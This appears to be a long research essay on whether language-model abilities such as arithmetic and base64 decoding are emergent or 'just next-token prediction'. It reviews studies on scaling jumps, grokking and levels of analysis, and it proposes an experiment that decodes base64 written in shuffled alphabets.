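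Zhang limits the argument to models trained to predict ordinary text and working without tools or written steps, which excludes those small networks. He also argues that orderly circuits form in models trained on a single subject because the training is so uniform, and that they break down when the text is mixed. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B are harder to dismiss, since they learned from very mixed text and still multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly when they answer immediately. Their post-training may have helped, and because they score just below 100 per cent, their method could still be called an approximation. But if an approximation can be this good, the theory no longer predicts where models will fail.

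Explanation and execution are also connected when a model can write out its steps, contrary to the claim that nothing connects them. When GPT-4o could answer in any format, it listed the letters one by one while decoding but gave only the final answer while encoding. Nonsense words give the fairest comparison because knowing English doesn't help with them. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, GPT-4o correctly decoded 28, 40 and 32 per cent of the nonsense texts, and correctly encoded 4, 0 and 4 per cent. Zhang regards writing out the steps as a way around the problem, not a solution to it. That is fair for answers given without written steps, but a model that writes out the steps is also applying the rule it can explain.

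## Are these abilities emergent?

Language models have gained some arithmetic abilities just by being made larger. GPT-3 got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion, and 80 per cent with 175 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives these figures as an example of what machine learning researchers call emergence, the abrupt appearance of an ability as models grow.

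In physics and biology, "emergent" usually describes a new higher-level organisation. Such organisation can develop gradually, and an ability can appear abruptly without it. Researchers compare the scores of many models to find out whether an ability appears abruptly, but they have to look inside a model to find a new organisation.

### Jumps in the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models scored close to zero on it as training computation grew by several powers of ten, and then accuracy rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian followed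 the same pattern.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also said that better training data might lower the scale at which an ability appears.

Many of their prompts contained a few solved examples. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues argued that the supposedly new abilities come from learning from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, researchers would need to explain one ability, learning from examples, instead of dozens, but it could still have appeared abruptly.

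### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with a single wrong character. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. The model then gets a single token right with probability $e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$. If the answer has *K* tokens and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

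$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{K}$$

The effect is large for long strings. The table shows it for a model that decodes base64 into a 130-character text, with independent errors on each character.

| Accuracy per character | Average number of wrong characters | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 99.9% | 0.13 | 88% |

If a series of models improved steadily from the top row to the bottom, they would go from almost never producing a perfect answer to nearly always producing one. On a test with fifty such strings, the model in the top row would have a 94 per cent chance of scoring zero, which would make it seem unable to do the task.

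Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each one correct, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact-match scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92 per cent of those jumps occurred under exact-match scoring or a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top choice.

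The GPT-3 figures for three-digit addition fit this account fairly well. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen quickly but without a sudden jump, by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the smallest and middle models and 13 between the middle and largest.

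Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that errors are not independent. In base64, an error may spoil a whole group of three characters. If that always happens, only the 44 groups can be treated as independent, and an accuracy of 95 per cent per character gives an exact-match accuracy of about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Differences in difficulty between texts also raise the share of texts decoded perfectly. For example, a model might get 99.9 per cent of characters right in ordinary sentences and 90 per cent in random keys. If half the texts are of each kind, its average per character is still about 95 per cent, but it decodes 44 per cent of the texts perfectly.

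Other dependencies make errors more likely. If a model loses its place in the string, it may get everything after that point wrong, and models tend to make more mistakes once the text contains their earlier ones. An error rate measured on short strings would then underestimate the rate on long ones. So we can't work out a model's per-character accuracy from its exact-match score without looking at its wrong answers, such as the many near misses in Base64Bench.

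### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had themselves considered the effect of scoring, and found that on six tasks the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But jumps in accuracy also occur on multiple-choice tests, so errors that accumulate over a long answer can't explain all of them.

A smoother score is not always a better measure of the ability either. The sum of 4,738 and 5,264 is 10,002. The answer 20,002 has one wrong digit but is off by 10,000, while 9,998 has no correct digits but is off by four. A model that gets more digits right has made progress, but not necessarily at estimating sums.

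In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size.

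Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with smoother measures. One was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing and gives each a probability of 0.25 scores

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but were still no better than 0.75. A model can improve in this way just by becoming less confident in its guesses. This weakens the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tests disappear.

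Scores on another test with a similar format improved from the start, so the models were probably not just learning to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions were harder. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. The researchers let the models write out their reasoning on the maths problems, so only the exam results are unaided.

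### The same model, trained again

Training starts from random parameters and presents its examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a jump in performance between two sizes could be partly luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. The models had hints about the position of each digit and wrote their answers backwards, which makes carrying easier. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success.

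Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size, 45 per cent at the next and 70 per cent at the third. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 31 per cent chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like a threshold at the third size. She also has an 11 per cent chance of seeing the ability appear at the second size and vanish at the third.

Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they replaced exact-match accuracy with the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. Models also needed a minimum size to add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Single-layer models never succeeded at this, although they added perfectly at the trained lengths. The first very successful runs appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

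The researchers also randomised the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model, and continued its training in 80 separate runs on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs ended with scores near zero and others with 25 per cent or more. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The difference depended mostly on whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which is a much simpler ability than adding 40-digit numbers.

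*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal change behind such a jump. The study used Pythia, a family of open-weight models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a string that had already occurred in the prompt. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies. The timing varied with the seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

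At the jump, some attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token or the token that the model had to copy. The researchers then gave 16 heads in the version saved just before the jump the attention patterns from the version saved just after it, which recovered most of the improvement. The models and tasks are simple, and most saved versions are 1,000 training steps apart, so "abrupt" only means within that interval. But the jump is in a probability, which can rise smoothly, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

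### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an even more dramatic change in small networks. They trained the networks on small sets of program-generated examples and tested them on new examples of the same kind. In some cases, a network's accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after it had overfitted its training examples, meaning that it did well on them but not on others. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

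Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what had changed inside a small transformer that learned modular addition. With 113 numbers, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 makes 17. There are only 12,769 possible problems, and a network can easily memorise the ones it trains on. The general method that it eventually learned turns addition into rotation around a circle, like the dials in the "Clock" account of GPT-J. In simplified form, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

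$$\sum_{k} \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}$$

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers *k*, each of which corresponds to a different speed of rotation. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. A wrong answer may come close on one circle, but it falls well short on others.

Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases, in which the network first memorises the training examples, then gradually builds the rotation method, and finally loses the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the sudden improvement comes in the last phase because until then the memorised answers interfere with the general method. The network therefore builds the parts responsible for the improvement before its test score rises.

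The delay doesn't seem to be inherent in arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image and language tasks, and eliminated it on the kind of data where researchers first found it. They attribute grokking to how training and test losses depend on the overall size of the network's parameters.

Large language models rarely overfit their training text as a whole, so grokking may be less important for them. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still fit some patterns in the text, such as addition, well before it fits the rest. In modular addition, at least, we know that one method replaced another more gradually than the test score improved.

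### Emergence as a new organisation

An engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following any of its molecules, because a few quantities such as pressure are enough. For Krakauer and colleagues, the core of emergence is a shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does, so that the details below it add little. They want to call a language model's ability emergent only when good performance comes with new high-level variables inside the network that explain the behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

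They list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold.

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, leads to a new organisation |
| Compression | The system uses a condensed internal representation to work better |
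| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it with others |

A jump in a test score doesn't by itself meet the condition of criticality, because the internal organisation must also change. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may work only once its last part is in place. Its performance then improves abruptly, but they would not call this emergence.

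Skill at many tasks isn't enough either. A calculator is good at many kinds of arithmetic because engineers built in a method for each. A network could likewise learn thousands of separate methods, or memorize answers, and then no shorter description of it would be possible. This is a particular worry for systems that take in a lot of outside knowledge. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a vast amount of text. In the extreme case, the network would represent every detail of the text separately and have no condensed model of any of it.

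Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They define emergent intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few concepts that are easy to adapt. They say language models have at best shown emergent capability. They expect many of these capabilities to exceed those of people, but only in the way calculators have for over a century.

Krakauer and colleagues seem too strict when they write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into the network. Training on modular addition rewards only correct answers, so the network was trained to add but was not told to do it by putting numbers on circles. Krakauer and colleagues themselves accept examples of emergence that evolved or were learned, such as the coordinated flight of a flock of birds.

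### Do encoding and arithmetic qualify?

The small network that learned modular addition probably meets the conditions of compression and novel bases. It uses a few rotations in place of thousands of memorised sums, and it correctly answers sums it was not trained on. Claude's line breaking is the best candidate in a large model, because Claude represents the character count compactly and a description in terms of line length predicts its behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

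It is less clear whether ordinary addition is emergent. The helix is a compact representation, and Claude's use of one addition feature in several kinds of text is a modest form of generalisation, but the rest of the calculation may be just a collection of heuristics. Krakauer and colleagues have the same doubt about a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model appeared to form a compact internal picture of the board, but a later study described it as a large collection of heuristics.

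The near-perfect multiplication scores of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B can't show whether the ability is emergent, because the conditions for emergence concern what happens inside the network. Base64 is undecided for the same reason. A model could regroup the bits, which would be a very compact method, or translate from a memorised table, which would involve almost no compression. GPT-4's direct decoding of Caesar ciphers fails the condition of generalisation, because its skill with shifts of 1 and 3 did not extend to a shift of 2, as if it had learned each common shift separately.

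### What a scaling curve can tell us

A model could convert text to base64 purely by memorising the encodings of three-character groups. If it knew 95 per cent of them, it would convert about 10 per cent of strings with 44 random groups perfectly. At 99 per cent, it would convert 64 per cent of the strings, and at 99.9 per cent, 96 per cent. Memorisation alone can therefore make scores rise steeply. In grokking, by contrast, a new method developed while the test score hardly moved.

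A developer can use a scaling curve to find how large a model has to be before it does a task reliably. With smoother scores, enough test questions and several seeds, the curve can also show whether smaller models already had part of the ability. But it gives little information about how a model does the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore distinguishes jumps that come from the choice of measure from "mechanistically emergent" capabilities, for which large models use a qualitatively different mechanism from small ones. It recommends looking for internal signs of progress that change before the visible jump.

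A model that outputs only next-token predictions, and is trained only to make them, can still have emergent abilities in either sense. The network that learned modular addition takes two numbers and outputs probabilities for a single token, the answer. It was trained only to predict that token, and it does so by rotation. A model can also learn skills abruptly while its training loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over many skills that the model may acquire at different times.

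Emergence conflicts with "next-token prediction" only if that phrase means looking up which tokens tend to follow which. A network that did only this would lack the new organisation that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence, but its scores could still jump as it memorised more patterns.

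## What evidence would tell the interpretations apart?

A pocket calculator that showed the answer to 4,729 × 8,316 one digit at a time would be a next-token predictor in the output-format sense. It would give "3" a probability of one, then "9", and so on to the end of 39,326,364. Any other system that produces text is one too, because the probability of a whole text is always a product of probabilities for single tokens.

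*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats generating a document token by token as statistically equivalent to generating it whole. Generating one token at a time also doesn't make a system short-sighted. The paper shows that if some test can distinguish a model's next *k* tokens from real text, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced.

The statement that language models output next-token predictions is therefore compatible with any feat they perform. It can serve as a plain definition, as it does in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which introduces language models this way before discussing how to make them solve specific tasks. "Next-token prediction" is an incomplete description of a chatbot's training objective because chatbots also go through post-training, so only the claim about how models work internally is left to test.

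### What "just" adds

Most of the public argument is about whether models are *just* next-token predictors, or "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), the phrase stood for a broad criticism of the size of models, the origin of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that criticism, and later users turned the phrase into a general theory of what models are.

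Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that the "parrot" and "next token predictor" slogans make different claims. Parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, but a system that predicts words might in principle use their meaning. Decoding random Base64 strings has little bearing on the parrot claim, because the strings have no meaning. A model could decode them perfectly even if Bender and colleagues are right about meaning.

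Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *LLMs are not like you and me* that models are essentially built to autocomplete and never form proper models of the world. His evidence is a series of errors from around the time of GPT-5's release. An illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers gave William Lyon Mackenzie King a death date earlier than his birth date, and a list of British prime ministers with an "r" in their names left out Churchill and Starmer. These errors show that the systems were unreliable, but not whether they used a faulty procedure or none. The first list was also an image, and the second depended on spelling, which models don't have direct access to. Marcus's "never" is too strong as well, since researchers have changed where Claude breaks a line by changing its internal character count.

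On the other side, Piper reports in The Argument that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text when asked. She concludes that next-token prediction is an ability the model can use, even in reverse, and doesn't define what the model is. But surprising words become probable after a request for them, so the example doesn't reveal much about how the model works. She also credits almost all of chatbots' intelligent behaviour to the work done after the base model is trained, while a reader who objected to her article credits the base model with almost all the information. The reader has the better case on arithmetic, because base models could already add almost without error.

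In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the slogan a confusion of levels. Besides the analogy with evolution, he points out that a child may learn that three plus three is six partly because this predicts the teacher's next word. Both comparisons show only that we can't infer a system's method from how it learned. Alexander also says that at a higher level the thoughts of people and models both look like "good, normal thinking", with steps such as carrying the one. That claim needs its own evidence, and Claude didn't carry the one when it added 36 and 59.

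Grzankowski and colleagues, who are philosophers, base their argument on what things are for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adjusting it for children, for instance by adding colours. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic product for that purpose, so on their view it is still just a water displacer. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable account of what a chatbot is for, but it doesn't explain how one works, just as calling Play-Doh a toy doesn't explain its chemistry. A base model that decodes base64 would be like WD-40 on this account, regardless of how it did the decoding.

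Their other argument is that token prediction can't explain why models differ in ability. Suppose one model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice but can't answer questions about baseball. Both predict tokens, so something else must explain the difference. In the same way, token prediction can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet decodes random strings and a small Llama model doesn't. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that models also map networks of relations between tokens, and they take attention's ability to draw on many earlier tokens as a sign of this. But a collection of heuristics would need attention as much as a general procedure would.

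Their main opponent, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact and finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems a model hasn't seen before. Much of his disagreement with them is about whether it is right to say that models "just" predict the next token.

### Three levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models, and the last column of the table applies them to base64.

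| Level | Question | Example: decoding "Q2F0" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Recover the original text, "Cat" |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Regroup bits, look up the group in a table, or recognise a familiar word |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Particular attention heads and neurons |

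One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same in whatever order the cashier enters the items. We can infer from this that the problem the register solves is addition, but not whether the machine has gears or a chip, or which method of adding it uses.

Piper and her reader can both be right, because they are mostly talking about the computational level, where it is true both that a chatbot predicts tokens and that it answers questions. Marcus does disagree with anyone who says that a model has learned the rule for base64, because both are making claims about the algorithmic level. The dispute over whether models add with a helix or a bag of heuristics is partly about the algorithm and partly about its implementation, so both descriptions may turn out to be true. Ku and colleagues warn that the line between these two levels is blurred in neural networks.

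They also borrow a distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, which depends on wording and other conditions. A model that fails a test may have the ability and not use it. To study a model's method, an experimenter has to remove as many of these conditions as possible. For judging products, Lin instead advises testing the complete system with its tools and settings. He cites GeneGPT, a system that scored 0.83 on a genomics test by calling outside databases, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That comparison is useful to a laboratory choosing software, but GeneGPT's score is little evidence of what its network can work out alone.

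### Do different abilities imply different thinking?

Some people conclude from differences in ability alone that models and people must think in quite different ways. They point out that models can write a long base64 string in seconds, which people can't do, and that many models fail to count fifty words, which people can do.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because an ability depends on speed, memory and practice as well as on method. Most adults can't multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads and Aaryan Shukla can, but nobody supposes he has a different kind of mind. He has had far more practice, and may use methods that anyone could learn. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also differed enormously in how well they multiplied when they answered directly.

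Similar abilities don't imply similar thinking. A programmer and a computer can both determine what a short Python program will print, but the programmer doesn't execute machine instructions in her head.

A common reply is to compare errors as well as successes, for example by training a person and a model on the same partly predictable sequence and checking whether they make mistakes in the same places. Psychologists have long used errors this way. People who see several coloured shapes very briefly sometimes combine them wrongly, and may remember a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. We would expect such errors from a system that processes several objects at once and uses the same representations of colour and shape for all of them. Ku and colleagues describe models for images and text that make similar mistakes, more often when the objects share features. These models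 also find an object with a unique feature easily, but get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. The similarity is modest evidence that people and these models share a constraint at the algorithmic level.

The same error can also have different causes. Someone who writes "own" for "owl" may have misread a letter or guessed from the context. Errors are good evidence only when the explanations being tested predict different errors, so the explanations have to be specific.

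### Four explanations of a decoded string

Suppose a model receives a base64 string and returns the right text. It may have memorised the encoded forms of many words and phrases along with their meanings. It may instead use a large set of heuristics, each of which favours certain letters after certain symbols, or it may have a general procedure for decoding. It may also have had help that the user can't see, either from a tool or from reasoning.

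A general procedure can take several forms. Let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the numbers that the four symbols of a group stand for. The numbers of the three original characters are then

$$s_1 = 4v_1 + \left\lfloor \frac{v_2}{16} \right\rfloor, \quad s_2 = 16\,(v_2 \bmod 16) + \left\lfloor \frac{v_3}{4} \right\rfloor, \quad s_3 = 64\,(v_3 \bmod 4) + v_4$$

These formulas reverse the encoding formulas in *Base64 encoding and decoding at almost the speed of a memory copy* (2019). In "Q2F0", the symbols stand for 16, 54, 5 and 52, which the formulas turn into 67, 97 and 116, the character codes for "Cat". Each character depends on only two neighbouring symbols, so a model could use three tables of at most 4,096 symbol pairs each instead of one table of some 860,000 groups. Ordinary programs also use tables for base64, because tables are faster.

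The table below shows what each explanation predicts for a model that works without visible reasoning.

| Test | Stored pairs | Many heuristics | General procedure | Hidden tool or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Fails | Partly right, and uneven across symbols | Right, with occasional slips | A tool is always right; reasoning usually is |
| Strings longer than any in training | Right only where the pieces are familiar | Becomes unreliable in ways that are hard to predict | Accuracy per group holds up to some length | A tool has no practical limit; reasoning runs out of tokens |
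| Shuffled alphabet | Fails | Mostly fails | Works if the procedure can take the alphabet from the prompt | A program that the model writes works; a standard decoder fails |
| Position of errors | Whole words or phrases change | Errors cluster at unusual combinations | Errors are scattered, or everything after a lost place is wrong | Hardly any, apart from copying slips |
| Changing a value inside the network | A whole remembered piece changes | Small effects, because other rules compensate | One predictable character changes | No effect if the answer comes from outside the network |

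A model that relies on stored answers should reproduce common hashes perfectly and have no partial success on unfamiliar ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which tests whether models can identify when they need a tool, rates the MD5 hash of "hello" as easy because a model may have memorised it. MD5 is an older hash function whose outputs for common words appear all over the web. The hardest items use altered hash functions with unusual constants, whose outputs no model can have seen.

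The programmer Nicholas Carlini recorded a base64 error of this sort in his tests of Mistral Medium, a French model from 2023. The encoded question asked for the year after George Washington's birth. Mistral gave the decoded text as "How many letters are in the English alphabet?" and answered that question instead. It also encoded its answer, 26, incorrectly as "MWY=", which decodes to "1f". A slip in a working procedure would have left most of the question intact, but Mistral seems to have detected only that the string was probably a question.

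A different error prompted *Base64Bench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to invent a record of an AI agent misbehaving, and it included made-up login data that it had encoded in base64 without running a program. In the decoded data, an identifier of 32 random-looking digits and letters was entirely correct. A long random key had long correct stretches but many wrong characters, and "dev_internal" had become "dev-internal".

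The correct group for "v_i" is "dl9p", but Gemini wrote "di1p", which is the correct group for "v-i". Turning the underscore into a hyphen requires the right change to both middle symbols, so one wrong symbol can't explain the error. Gemini most likely substituted the more usual spelling and then converted it correctly. It seems to have used a procedure that familiar text can disrupt. However, Gemini had reasoned before it wrote the record, so the example isn't strictly unaided.

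In decoding, the position of an error within its group can also help tell the interpretations apart. Misreading one symbol can make at most two neighbouring characters wrong, whereas confusing one remembered group with another can make all three wrong.

Another good test is to delete a symbol from the middle of the string. An ordinary decoder then splits the rest of the string in the wrong places and produces gibberish. A reader of *Base64Bench* reported that such damage barely affects models' decoding. If this is generally true for ordinary prose, models don't simply count off groups of four from the beginning. They may recognise familiar pieces wherever these start, or try different cuts and keep those that make sense. Random text has no familiar pieces, and no cut makes more sense than another, so a model that relies on either method should do much worse on it.

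Hidden tools, such as company software that detects base64 and decodes it before it reaches the model, are the easiest explanation to test. An experimenter can rule them out by running an open-weight model on her own computer. The published scores already make this explanation unlikely, because a decoding program would not get only 58 per cent of random strings right and narrowly miss many of the others.

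### Decoding with a shuffled alphabet

The order of the symbols in base64 is a convention. A common variant for web addresses replaces "+" and "/" with "-" and "_". If "F" and "V" swapped places, "Cat" would become "Q2V0", which a model that still used the standard alphabet would decode as "Cet". The 64 symbols have about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so nearly all of them are certain to be new to any model. A new order changes only the numbers that the symbols stand for, not the formulas for regrouping. The prompt has to include the new order, because nobody could decode the string without it.

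No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. It would be cheap to run, and a good version might look like this.

The experiment should mainly test large open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, without tools and with every token recorded. Commercial models that let users turn reasoning off, such as Claude Sonnet 5, would be a useful addition. The experiment should also include at least one small model, since small models seem to rely mostly on familiar text. A short trial run would show which models refuse. *Base64Bench* had to disguise its made-up access keys because models and safety filters kept blocking strings that looked like real ones.

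Each test string would have 30 random keyboard characters, which Base64 encodes as ten groups with no equals signs. The score would be the share of groups decoded correctly, because scoring only exact matches of whole strings could hide a partial ability. A second set of ordinary sentences would show how much context helps.

Tokenisation could also affect the results. Tokenisers divide standard base64 into tokens that suit it, because it is common on the web, but they might split a string written in a shuffled alphabet into odder pieces. The best way to prevent this is to use the same strings in both conditions. About one in twenty of the 16.8 million possible four-symbol groups decodes to three keyboard characters under the standard alphabet. The same proportion does so under a shuffled alphabet, so roughly 44,000 groups are readable under both. If an experimenter builds every string from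 these groups, the model receives the same tokens each time, and only the order of the symbols in the instructions differs. A further set of strings with spaces between the symbols would test whether the usual division into tokens matters.

A model might fail only because it has trouble using a table of 64 symbols, so the standard condition should also include a table, in the same format but with the symbols in the usual order. The model should also do two simpler tasks with the shuffled table. In one, it rewrites the string in standard symbols without decoding it. In the other, it labels each symbol as standing for an odd or even number, which takes a look-up and a very small calculation.

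These controls allow a numerical prediction. Suppose that a model decodes 95 per cent of groups with the standard table and rewrites 99 per cent of symbols correctly with the shuffled one. If it can do one step after the other and the errors are independent, it should decode

$$0.99^4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.91$$

or about 91 per cent of the shuffled groups.

Sample size should be counted in strings, because errors within a string may depend on each other. With 400 strings in each condition and a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points between strings' scores, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about four points. The strings should be spread over forty shuffled alphabets, in case one happens to be easy. By comparison, *Base64Bench* used fifty strings of each kind, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 58 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points.

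The experimenter should write down what each result would mean before she runs the test. The table assumes that the model passes the controls.

| Result with shuffled alphabets | What it would support |
|---|---|
| About 91 per cent of groups right | A procedure that takes the alphabet from the prompt |
| Almost none right, and the answers fit the standard alphabet | A skill tied to the usual symbols |
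| Almost none right, and the answers are fluent English | Guessing from what texts usually contain |
| Some combinations of symbols nearly always right, others nearly always wrong | Heuristics |
| No errors, even on much longer strings | A hidden tool |

Success would be more informative than failure. The chance of guessing a group of three characters correctly is about 1 in 860,000, so even a score of 20 per cent would be far better than chance, and stored encodings wouldn't help the model reach it. But the model might still succeed without regrouping any bits, by converting the new symbols into standard ones internally and then using whatever skill it already has.

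Failure would not show that the model lacks a procedure for ordinary base64. A general procedure, in the sense used here, only has to work for every input of one kind, and a person who had memorized the standard tables would also struggle with new ones. The model may also be able to look up symbols and decode groups but lack the layers to do both in one pass. To check this, the experimenter could let it write the string in standard symbols first. The model would no longer be unaided, but if its accuracy then rises to its level on ordinary base64, it had both skills and couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

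### Which tests already exist

For base64, only the random-string test in the table of rival predictions has solid results. They suggest that the larger models don't rely on stored pairs alone, but they don't rule out either heuristics or a general procedure. The test most similar to the shuffled alphabet is the Caesar cipher with an unusual shift, which GPT-4 could almost never decode directly.

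Researchers have tested long strings, but nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how long the strings in the training data were. Web pages often contain whole pictures in base64, which can run to many thousands of characters, so a test string of 3,200 characters may be no longer than some the model was trained on.

It would be easy to study where errors occur, because the records of all the answers in *Base64Bench* are public. The published analysis gives only overall similarity. Someone could check how many errors stay within one group, how often everything after a certain point is wrong, and whether random strings and sentences differ in these respects.

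No one appears to have published an experiment that changes the internal values a model uses to decode base64. *Base64Bench* suggests this as a project for someone else. The Claude studies of addition and line breaks show how it might be done.

### Why known training data would help most

All these tests have to work around not knowing what the model saw in training. A researcher who trains a model herself doesn't have this problem, and a known collection of training text can also help. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) drew 100,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text on which the models under test had trained. It gave each model the beginning of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued it correctly by always choosing the most likely token. Some passages are easy to continue without having seen them, so it used versions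 of GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, as a control, and these reproduced far fewer passages.

For base64, a researcher could leave a random tenth of the 860,000 keyboard groups out of the training data. In a million encoded strings of 44 groups each, every remaining group would still appear more than fifty times on average. A model that had learned a table of whole groups would decode the groups it had seen and fail on the 86,000 missing ones, while a model that regrouped bits would do equally well on both. A model with the smaller tables of symbol pairs would also decode the missing groups, so the researcher should leave out some pairs as well, such as "2" followed by "F" in the middle of a group. Behavioural tests on a commercial model cannot separate these methods as cleanly, because any group or pair might have been in its training data.

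The researcher could use the same setup to test the other rows of the table, by training on strings of up to 120 characters and testing on strings of 240, or by training on a hundred alphabets and testing on new ones. She should train several copies with different random seeds, since chance can decide whether a model learns a skill at all. She could also mix the base64 into ordinary text in different proportions, because a network with little else to learn may find a tidier method than a general model does.

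Such an experiment would show which methods next-token training can produce and from what data, but a commercial model such as Claude or GPT could still have learned a different method. Open-weight models trained on public collections of text are a compromise, because researchers can search their training text and change their activations. The test would be informative only if these models could decode random strings well enough, and most of the small models in *Base64Bench* could not.
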